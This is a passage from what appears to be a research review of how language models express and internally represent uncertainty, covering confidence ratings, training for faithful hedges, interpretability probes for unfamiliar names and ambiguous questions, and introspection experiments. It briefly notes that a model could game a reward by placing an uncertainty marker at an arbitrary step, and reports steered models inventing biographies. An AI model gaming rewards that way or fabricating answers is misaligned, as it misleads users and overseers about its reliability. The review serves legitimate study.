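A fuller statement would list the answers the model is choosing between. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can summarize their own range of answers. To score a summary, they hid a word in a new answer from the same model and had a second model guess it, once with the summary as context and once with 50 sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the second model should assign the same probabilities to its guesses both times. Even reasoning models struggled to write faithful summaries unaided, but models could do so when given a set of their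 own sampled answers.

A model's alternative answers can help reveal the cause of its uncertainty, as in the diagnoses by Nan and colleagues. But the model apparently has to see those answers written out first, as an outside observer would.

### Confidence at the step where an error occurs

Some systems ask a model to rate its confidence after each reasoning step so that it can go back when the rating falls. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, tested whether the rating falls at the step where the reasoning first goes wrong. Four models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After each step, they rated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far, each as a percentage. Claude Opus 5.5 looked for the first wrong step without seeing the ratings. It found the exact step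 in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions with known errors that were used to check its accuracy.

Theron analysed 2,017 faulty solutions, all to problems that the model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts.

| Model | Average confidence in the first wrong step | Errors with a drop of at least 10 points | Matched correct steps with such a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
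| Mistral 7B | 99.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 14.7B | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The drops occur in the rating of the solution so far. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the ratings distinguished sound steps from faulty ones no better or only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.500 to 0.561 where chance is 0.5. A step's position alone scored 0.69 to 0.74 across all steps, because later steps are more likely to follow an error.

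A model can make a mistake with complete confidence, so these results don't show that the models were uncertain at the step they got wrong. However, the models sometimes solved these problems and sometimes failed, so the outcome was uncertain, and ratings above 95% did not reflect that. Theron did not compare the ratings with the token probabilities, so the probabilities may have reflected uncertainty that the ratings did not.

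The models did respond to low confidence ratings inserted by the experimenter. Theron cut off each solution after the first wrong step, set both ratings to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The low ratings raised the share of correct final answers from 21.2% to 27.5% for Qwen2.5, from 10.6% to 20.8% for Llama 3.1, from 4.7% to 8.4% for Mistral and from 2.0% to 24.5% for Phi-4. Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 reached about 38% when the prompt also told them to re-examine earlier steps after a rating below 50%.

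Doubt in the wrong place did harm. After a correct step, a low rating reduced Llama 3.1's share of correct answers from 81.8% to 68.8%. A monitor that inserts low ratings therefore has to be right often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses. For Llama 3.1, the gain is 10.2 points at a wrong step and the loss is 13.0 points at a correct one, so at least

13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) ≈ 56%

of the monitor's warnings must be correct. The models' own ratings were not accurate enough to locate the errors, even though a warning in the right place helped.

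In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five versions of small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced one earlier result with a wrong value. A probe of the hidden states separated altered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly, with scores above 0.98. When the models had to state their confidence, they used essentially two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often with either.

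But the wrong value didn't reliably make the models uncertain. For the ordinary models, the highest token entropy in the response identified the altered inputs no better than chance. High stated confidence may therefore have matched the models' measured uncertainty, even though their hidden states contained information about the error. The probe was close to chance at predicting whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer.

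### Training models to express uncertainty

Training can greatly improve how well a model's stated uncertainty matches the spread of its answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes methods for correcting overconfident statements. Most aim to make confidence match correctness, but Eikema and colleagues aim for faithfulness, where confidence matches the spread of answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and calculated how often the other samples contradicted each answer. They then added a hedge to each answer to reflect that rate, from "impossible" to "certain", and trained the model on the hedged answers.

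This training raised OLMo 2 13B's faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 for a prompt asking for uncertainty. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley, while its samples named several other people. A user can tell from the hedge not to rely on the name, but can't tell whether the title is ambiguous or the model lacks the knowledge.

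Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to give a confidence score for each sentence. They also ask the model to predict what share of its scores will match the consistency of its sampled answers. A response with better scores than the model's other attempts receives extra weight in training, according to the factor

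1 + [1 − (predicted share − actual share)²].

If three of four scores match but the model predicts that only one will, the factor is 1 + (1 − 0.5²) = 1.75. An exact prediction gives a factor of 2. This extra signal improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Scoring sentences is a form of output localization.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared a confidence score at the end of a response with a marker that the model can write at any point in its reasoning. For the score p, the reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

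q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p².

This is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049.

For the marker, a correct answer earns 5 points without it and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without it and earns 0 with it. Using the marker pays off when

3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q),

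which means when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, training raised the share of wrong answers that contained a marker from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may have come from formatting. Before training, the model completed the required answer line in only 58.9% of responses, compared with 99.9% afterwards.

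The trained model used the marker throughout its reasoning. But the reward depends on whether the marker appears and whether the final answer is right, not on where the marker appears. A model could therefore earn the full reward by recognizing a difficult question and placing the marker at an arbitrary step. Guo and colleagues showed that hidden states near the first marker help predict a wrong final answer, but this does not show that the marked step caused the error.

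Rewards for confidence scores, hedges and markers don't require a model to name the part of the question that causes its uncertainty. To reward localization, training could have the model name a phrase, then measure how much more the entropy of the answers falls when that phrase is clarified than when a different one is. A fixed copy of the model would have to supply the answers, because otherwise the model could increase its reward by becoming less certain about the original question. The training would also have to include questions that no clarification helps with, so that the model could learn to say when its uncertainty comes from its own lack of knowledge.

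## What inside a model marks an ambiguous question or an unfamiliar name?

A model's explanation of its uncertainty can leave out information that its hidden states contain, as Goel and colleagues found with arithmetic problems. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for signals that a question is ambiguous or a name is unfamiliar. Such a signal locates a cause of uncertainty only if it points to particular words in the question and changing the signal changes how uncertain the answer is.

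### Four techniques

A probe is a small program that reads information from a model's hidden state. It usually multiplies each number in the state h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability, σ(w · h + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Even if a probe is accurate, the model may not use that information.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into simpler components. It is a separate network that learns a large collection of directions d_j and approximates each hidden state as

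h ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j,

where most of the amounts a_j are zero. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalizes the number of nonzero amounts, which tends to produce directions that people can interpret.

Steering adds a multiple α of a direction d to the hidden state h while the model runs, replacing h with h + αd. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction can influence behaviour, not just correlate with it.

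Activation patching uses two runs of the model on different inputs. The experimenter copies the hidden state at one layer and one token from the first run into the second, then lets the second run continue. If the second run's output moves towards the first run's, the copied state contained something that affects the output.

### Directions for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study how Google's Gemma 2 models represent names. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name.

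Each direction's score was the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. A direction active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find directions that work for all four types of name, the researchers compared each direction's lowest score across the types and chose the direction with the highest. They chose directions for unknown names the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best directions were in the middle layers. One was active on the known names "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the unknown names "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

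Steering along these directions changed whether the model answered. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" direction led it to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had declined to discuss without steering. On average, though, strengthening this direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

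The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the experiment shows the directions' effects at unusual strength. Ferrando and colleagues added them at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn, so we can't attribute the change in refusals to the name's position alone.

When a model recalls a fact about an entity, early layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. Attention heads in later layers then copy facts about the entity from that token to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. A second experiment changed the model's state only at the name. Strengthening the "unknown" direction there reduced the heads' attention to the name, even for known names, and strengthening the "known" direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may thus cause uncertainty partly by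 interrupting the transfer of facts, but Ferrando and colleagues did not measure how much the answers varied.

They also found a direction at the end of the question that helped predict wrong answers, with a score of 0.732 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary text, it was active on, for example, a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Because the model has read the whole question by that point, this signal doesn't show which part of the question is responsible.

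### What later studies found

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a related mechanism in another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where signals for known entities suppress the model's default tendency to decline to answer. When these signals wrongly suppress that tendency, the model can invent an answer.

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, studied the Pythia models, whose training text is public, so they could check how often names appeared in it. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented name 0 to 2 times. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, probes at the last token of a name distinguished real from invented names with scores above 0.9. As in Gemma 2, the signal was strongest near the middle layers.

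The Pythia models overwhelmingly preferred specific completions to vaguer ones, even for invented names. A person who knows only that the cyclist Allan Peiper is Australian could complete "Allan Peiper was born in" with "Australia" instead of guessing a town. The models' preference is not surprising, because they are base models from 2023 with no training to decline questions, but it shows that a model can represent a name as unfamiliar without becoming more cautious.

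The same gap exists in newer, chat-trained models. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked twelve models from four families about 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the end of the question separated real from invented names with scores of 0.859 to 0.934. A classifier given only the spelling of the names scored 0.786, so spelling may account for part of the probe's success.

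Of these four models, only Gemma 4 12B ever declined to answer, while the other three gave 1,600 answers each. Gemma declined 44% of the time for real names and 62% for invented ones, but its refusals also depended on the subject. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their occupation, and 3% for cities.

For 42 well-known athletes, steering Gemma 4's hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. For obscure and invented athletes, steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model made up biographies. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals and garbled the text. Brzezinka computed the direction from the same athletes used in the test. The results are good evidence that the direction can control refusals, but because Brzezinka applied it at every token, they are no evidence about the role of the name's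 position.

The finding that models represent whether a name is familiar has therefore held up across several model families. How that signal affects refusal depends on the model's training. Whether the signal varies gradually with fame is less settled. It rose with Wikipedia page views in the Polish-adapted models that Brzezinka tested, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, but the correlation was at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3.

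Familiarity also differs from certainty about an answer. When Brzezinka tested how well several scores predicted wrong answers, semantic entropy scored 0.76 to 0.81 across all four models, while the familiarity probe ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. The lowest figure partly reflects a rule that counted refusals as correct. "President Bush" is a very familiar name, so a familiarity signal would probably give no warning even when a model is evenly divided between 1989 and 2001.

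A familiar name can also be linked to contradictory facts. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained GPT-2 XL on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of them had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as their university. A comparison model was trained on only one version of each person's biography. Pham and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into a provisional prediction and computed its entropy. In both models, the entropy fell through the middle layers. From layer 40 of 48, it kept falling in the comparison model but rose in the model trained on conflicting facts.

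The uncertainty thus became visible much later than the layers where familiarity signals are strongest, at the point where the answer begins. Pham and colleagues also patched the model at that point, and patching the most effective attention layer changed 23.5% of the answers. This helps locate the conflict within the network, but it doesn't show which part of the question the conflict comes from.

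### A few neurons for ambiguous questions

A familiarity signal cannot detect that a familiar phrase has two readings. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for a signal of ambiguity itself. They used AmbigQA and SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on a time or place. Each ambiguous question, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", had a clearer version, in this case "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?"

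Probes trained on the average of the hidden states of all the tokens in a question classified 91% to 97% of the test questions correctly across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers then added noise to the neurons (individual numbers in the hidden state) with the largest weights in the probe. Accuracy fell most when they disturbed one neuron in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons stood out in both datasets, and probes that used only these neurons were almost as accurate as the full ones. The signal appeared early in the models, and accuracy levelled off before layer 5.

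To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, the researchers steered the models on ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly. The table gives the percentage of these questions on which the models declined to answer or asked for clarification after steering.

| Model | Neurons selected | AmbigQA, selected neurons | AmbigQA, all neurons | SituatedQA, selected neurons | SituatedQA, all neurons |
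|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 93.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18.0 | 68.8 | 23.8 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13.2 | 53.6 | 11.6 | 56.8 |

Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer 17% to 56% of the ambiguous questions they had declined. These are large effects for so few neurons. However, the steering direction came from comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones that a model had declined, so it may represent declining to answer as much as ambiguity.

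Question length could explain the probe results more simply, because the clear versions usually contain extra words. In many language models, a few neurons take extremely large values at the first token and much smaller ones elsewhere. If such a neuron has the value M at the first token and almost zero at the others, its average over T tokens is about M/T. With M = 300, the average is 30 for a 10-token question and 25 for a 12-token one, so a probe could separate short questions from long ones using this average alone.

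If the neurons respond to question length, that would explain why one neuron is enough, why the signal appears so early, and why the same neurons stand out in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that their few-neuron probes correctly labelled 88.7% to 98.5% of 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions, but such questions also tend to be long. A better check would be to add uninformative words, such as "Please tell me", to the ambiguous questions and see whether the probe then labels them clear.

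Even a perfect ambiguity detector might not locate the ambiguity. Averaging over the tokens discards the signal's position, so a probe could detect that the question about the man in the suit is ambiguous without showing whether "the man" or "the bank" is the source. Zhang and colleagues leave a token-by-token analysis to future work.

Such an analysis would also be difficult because these models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a word cannot depend on anything that comes later. When a model reaches "Bush" in "When did President Bush take office after defeating Al Gore?", it has not yet processed the words that show which Bush the user means. A model may be able to detect a missing detail only at the end of the question. The strongest signal could therefore appear several words after the phrase that needs clarifying.

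### Four kinds of doubt, token by token

*U-Space* produces a token-by-token record of the text the model writes, rather than of the input. Braun and colleagues started from published lists of 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty. A separate language model sorted both lists into four categories.

| Category | Words for doubt |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | ambiguous, unclear, puzzling |
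| Incompleteness | unknown, undetermined, unexplained |
| Conflicting evidence | contradictory, inconsistent, inconclusive |
| General uncertainty | doubtful, dubious, debatable |

For each word, the method finds the direction in a middle layer that tends to make the model more likely to write that word. The direction for word a is

g_a = (WJ)ᵀe_a,

where J describes how a small change in the middle layer affects the last layer on average, W converts the last layer into scores for the words in the vocabulary, and e_a selects word a. In each category, the method averages the directions for the doubt words and subtracts the average for the certainty words, which removes what the two groups have in common. It then adjusts the four results so that they are at right angles to each other. Measuring how far a hidden state points along each one gives four numbers per token.

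Braun and colleagues score a response by combining the four numbers at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, then multiplying the result by the average token entropy of the reasoning. They tested how well this score predicted wrong answers on four benchmarks, with 1,000 questions from each. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone scored 0.686, close to *U-Space*'s 0.711. The comparison below is fairer because it is between responses of similar length.

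| Model | *U-Space* | Token entropy alone | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.684 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| Magistral Small | 0.683 | 0.626 | 0.636 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and the method needs no repeated sampling or labelled answers. It scored 0.686 on the 77% of Gemma 4 responses whose reasoning contained none of the listed doubt words, so it does more than detect those words.

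These benchmarks test the overall score, not whether the method assigns the right kind of doubt to the right place. The evidence on kinds of doubt comes mainly from small sets of paired prompts for Qwen3.5, with twelve pairs per category. In one pair, the ambiguous question describes a morning van and an evening van, then says "it" was three-quarters full, while the clear version says which van. Braun and colleagues averaged the differences between the hidden states for such pairs to get a direction for each category, then looked up the vocabulary items closest to it. The word "ambiguous" was the second closest of 248,320 items to the ambiguity direction. But the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence overlapped considerably, with similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

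The token-by-token readings are harder to judge because Braun and colleagues present only selected examples. In one, Qwen3.5 answers a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The reading is incompleteness where the answer says that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, which makes sense. It then changes to ambiguity at "play" and ends with general uncertainty at "her", though neither word seems doubtful. The display also shows only the proportions of the four kinds of doubt, so every token has a leading kind even when there is hardly any doubt.

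The evidence that steering makes a model hesitate is also limited to examples from Qwen3.5, with no success rates. Braun and colleagues steered either the whole prompt or 50 tokens of the reasoning. In the prompt experiments, the vectors they added were 3% to 17% as long as the hidden states, far shorter than those of Ferrando and colleagues, although they covered about a third of the model's layers.

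A peak in the readings shows where the model represents doubt in its reasoning or answer, but not which input word caused the doubt. Steering the whole prompt doesn't identify that word either.

### Patching a model's estimate of what it knows

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, come closer to such a link because they changed hidden states at individual positions in the question. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and recorded the share that was correct. They trained a probe to predict this share from the last layer at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The probe's output estimates whether the model knows the answer.

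The patching experiment used questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" (a former prime minister of Malaysia). Teplica and colleagues ran the model on the normal question, then again with the embeddings of the name set to zero. In each further run, they kept those embeddings at zero but restored the original hidden state of one token at one layer. They measured how far each restoration brought back the probability m of the correct answer and the probe's confidence p.

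If the model uses the same components to answer a question and to represent whether it knows the answer, both quantities should recover together:

(m_restored − m_blank) / (m_normal − m_blank) = (p_restored − p_blank) / (p_normal − p_blank).

For example, suppose blanking the name lowers p from 0.9 to 0.3 and m from 0.8 to 0.1. If restoring one hidden state raises p halfway back, to 0.6, m should also rise halfway, to 0.45. Across 100 questions, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in m in most cases. Switching off whole components of the models gave similar but weaker results, with a median of 33%.

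The restorations that mattered were in early layers at the tokens of the name and in later layers at the end of the question. This pattern matches the route that facts take in the experiments of Ferrando and colleagues, and it links the probe's confidence to the name. Restoring a single position was not always enough. For example, restoring the embedding of just one token in "Google Street View" had little effect.

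The probe's confidence didn't always rise and fall with the probability of the correct answer. In a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the correct answer, also "Google", less probable. Teplica and colleagues added the probe and trained it to predict whether answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't show that the model itself uses this estimate. Blanking out a name measures how much the answer depends on it, not whether the name is unclear.

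### From an internal signal to a cause in the input

To connect an internal signal to a cause in the input, an experimenter could alter the hidden state at one position in the question and measure the change in the entropy of the answers. For position i and layer ℓ, the effect is

Δ(i, ℓ) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, h(i, ℓ) ← h′(i, ℓ)),

where x is the original question, Y the answer, h the original hidden state and h′ its replacement.

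In the Bush question, the replacement could come from a run in which the user wrote "President George W. Bush". Clarifying the name in the text lowered the entropy from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. Suppose copying only the state at "Bush" into the unclear question lowers the entropy to 0.6 bits. The change at that position then accounts for 0.4 bits of the 0.531-bit drop, or about 75%. The experimenter would repeat this with a run about the elder Bush and average the results, since each reading may affect the entropy differently.

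The result depends on which layer's states are copied. After the first few layers, the states at "take" and "office" may also contain information about which Bush the user means, because those words come after the name. By the last layers, the state at the end of the question contains nearly everything that determines the answer, so copying it would almost always work and would not show which part of the question caused the uncertainty. The test should therefore begin in the early layers, where the clarification is still confined to the name. Copying states from a harmless rewording of the question would show how much the procedure disturbs the model, and copying states at several positions at once would reveal causes that work together.

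The same test could show whether a familiarity or ambiguity direction contributes to uncertainty. At one phrase, the experimenter would change only the part of the hidden state that lies along that direction. If weakening the ambiguity direction at "Bush" lowered the entropy and weakening it at "take office" did not, the direction would be part of why the name causes uncertainty. Refusal rates cannot replace entropy in this test, because steering an unfamiliar name towards "familiar" can turn a refusal into an invented biography, and if the model invents a different biography each time, the entropy of its answers rises.

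## Can a model report where its internal state has been disturbed?

A model may have a signal of doubt at a particular word, but this helps a user only if the signal affects what the model writes. If a model reports that "Bush" makes it unsure, the report is faithful only if a signal at that word caused the model to name it. This is hard to study with natural uncertainty because nobody knows in advance which word is responsible, so researchers disturb the hidden state at a chosen position, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model where the disturbance is.

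### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for counting a model's description of its own internal state as introspective. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a model that reports being unsure because of the name "Bush".

| Criterion | What it requires | In the Bush example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct. | Clarifying the name lowers the entropy. |
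| Grounding | The description causally depends on the state it describes. | Changing the state at the name changes the report. |
| Internality | The influence does not pass through text the model has already written. | The model does not infer its doubt from its own varied answers. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents a fact about its state and does not merely turn the state into words. | The model represents its doubt about "Bush" and is not just more likely to write "Bush". |

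Lindsey illustrates the last criterion with an example in which an experimenter stimulates a model's neurons so that it tends to write "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" without having represented anything about its own thoughts.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the internal state. They accept a case in which Google's Gemini correctly inferred from the consistency of its recent responses that its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, was low. This case fails the internality criterion. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which a different model inferred the temperature equally well from the same text, so the first model had no privileged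 access, meaning a way of knowing its state that an outside observer lacks.

Lindsey tested Anthropic's Claude models by adding a concept vector to their hidden states. He computed each vector as the difference between the hidden states for text that involves a concept and for text that does not. He told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. When he injected a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed and identified the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey acknowledges that these experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation and that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation.

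### Why a yes-or-no question is not enough

An injected vector can also make a model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B. After a strong injection at the earliest layer, the model appeared to detect the disturbance in 97.3% of trials. But the same injection shifted the scores towards "yes" about as much for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment (3.22) as for the question about the injection (3.19).

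Asking where the disturbance is avoids this problem, because a general tendency to say yes does not favour any one position. Hahami and colleagues disturbed the same model's internal state at one of ten sentences, and the model identified the sentence in up to 88% of trials, compared with 10% by chance. This worked only when they disturbed the early layers, and accuracy was no better than chance from about layer 8 onwards.

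### Ten positions and the option of "none"

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, combine detection and localization in one task. The prompt lists ten labelled words, such as "assess", "explore" and "visualize". In some runs, the experimenter disturbs the hidden state of one word by adding a concept vector several times as long as the state itself. In other runs, the experimenter changes nothing. The model must answer with the label of the disturbed word or with "none". Zou and colleagues score only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot infer the disturbance from its own earlier text.

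The labels were digits, letters or number words, each in normal and shuffled order. The table shows the average over these six settings, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Percentage correct | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, after an injection | 54 (44 to 65) | 44 (27 to 72) | 66 (39 to 84) |
| "None", without an injection | 89 (73 to 97) | 63 (13 to 97) | 88 (50 to 100) |

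All three models did much better than the 10% expected from guessing among the positions. Many of Qwen's and Gemma's errors were failures to report anything. When they named a position after an injection, they were right about 87% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama. Llama also named a position in 37% of the runs without an injection, so its reports would be much less useful in practice.

The results depend heavily on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of undisturbed runs, compared with 97% for letters in normal order. These percentages are imprecise because they come from 30 prompts per setting, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling error alone.

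### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads that matter for this task. Gate heads, in the middle layers, influence whether the model reports a position, and router heads, in a later layer, influence which position it reports.

To find the gate heads, they trained a selection procedure to choose 32 heads in each model, or 3% to 4% of its heads. They then tested the choice with activation patching, replacing these heads' outputs in disturbed runs with their outputs from undisturbed runs. This raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma.

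Zou and colleagues found the router heads by patching every head separately and measuring the loss of accuracy. Most heads made almost no difference, but one head in Llama and two in each of the other models stood out. After an injection, these heads pay more attention to the token just after the disturbed word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word instead, Qwen named the new position in 63% of trials and the position of the actual injection in 2%. The figures were 70% and 4% for Llama, and 36% and 28% for Gemma, so the router heads have less control over Gemma's answers.

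The next experiment patched both groups in an undisturbed run. The table gives the percentage of answers that named any position.

| Heads with outputs from a disturbed run | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 10.6 | 37.2 | 12.2 |
| Router heads only | 14.1 | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Gate heads only | 36.2 | 67.7 | 42.7 |
| Both groups | 50.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Supplying the location through the router heads barely increased reports, while changing the gate heads increased them a lot. Zou and colleagues also combined the gate outputs from an injection at one position with the router outputs from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the router outputs in 38% to 40% of trials and the position used for the gate outputs in 3% to 5%. A model can therefore have information about where a disturbance is and still answer "none".

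The gate heads also respond better to some concepts than to others. An attention head compares a query, which is a list of numbers from the position where it is reading, with a key, which is a list from each earlier token. The match is strong if the two lists are large and point in similar directions. For concepts that the models located well, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for concepts they located badly, but the gate heads' queries matched that change 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. If the same holds for natural uncertainty, a model may fail to report a strong signal of doubt because these heads are not sensitive to its direction.

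### Favourable conditions

Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave each model its best accuracy. The added vectors were three times as long as the original hidden state in Qwen, six times in Llama and five times in Gemma. They then tested a large English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately. They split these into training, validation and test sets, so the test prompts were new, but the test concepts were still among those the model located best. Accuracy for a typical concept would presumably be lower.

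Zou and colleagues ran two controls to test simpler explanations. In the first, they replaced a listed word with the concept word itself and injected nothing. The models named its position in only 1% to 11% of trials, so an unusual word in the text does not produce the effect. In the second, they injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. Accuracy was 0.8% for Qwen, 6.7% for Llama and zero for Gemma, and the models named positions about as often as they did without an injection. They take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector.

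The comparison is uneven, however, because only the concepts were selected for high accuracy. The random directions also seem to have left some information about location. When the models named a position after a random injection, Qwen was right in about 25% of cases and Llama in about 27%, both well above 10%. Gemma showed no such effect.

Other experiments suggest that models can locate random disturbances. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations on one of two sentences, either by adding random noise or by setting random values to zero. Each of the eight models, which had 8 to 36 billion parameters, identified the disturbed sentence with at least about 80% accuracy at some strengths of disturbance, and most reached 100%. To check that the models were not simply favoring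 the disturbed sentence regardless of the question, the researchers also asked other questions about the pair, such as which sentence was about animals. Over a range of strengths, the models could locate the disturbance and still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly.

Fornasiere and colleagues' tests were easier than Zou and colleagues'. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a whole sentence at every layer and had the model choose between only two positions, while Zou and colleagues disturbed one word at one layer and let the model answer "none". In Zou and colleagues' task, a random disturbance could provide information about its location but affect the gate heads too little to produce a report.

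A probe can also easily recover the location of an injection from a model's hidden states. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to identify which of nine sentences they had disturbed in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published versions from throughout its training. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right in 98.3% of trials, while the model's own answers were right in 11.1%, the rate expected by chance. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so a poor score may reflect the choice of layer rather than a general inability.

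Rubin and colleagues recovered the location even from networks with random weights. Immediately after the list of sentences, the probe was right in 31.5% of trials, compared with 11.5% without an injection. Attention spreads the effects of a strong disturbance to later tokens even in an untrained network. Natural doubt about a name may have a much weaker effect, or one that only a trained network can produce.

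### Reports about a model's own probabilities

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied models without disturbing them. They tested whether 21 open models could report on the probabilities they assign to text, which are also what determines their entropy. For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one, the model's direct preference is

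D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They also asked the model which sentence was better and computed its stated preference from the probabilities of the two possible answers. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model. The comparison with a similar model is necessary because two models may agree just from having learned the same facts about English.

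The models did well on the grammar task by either measure, but the correlation between their stated and direct preferences was never above 0.25. After accounting for how similar two models were, Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage in reporting on themselves. For example, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random starting point. The researchers found the same result when they asked models to choose the next word in Wikipedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random word sequences.

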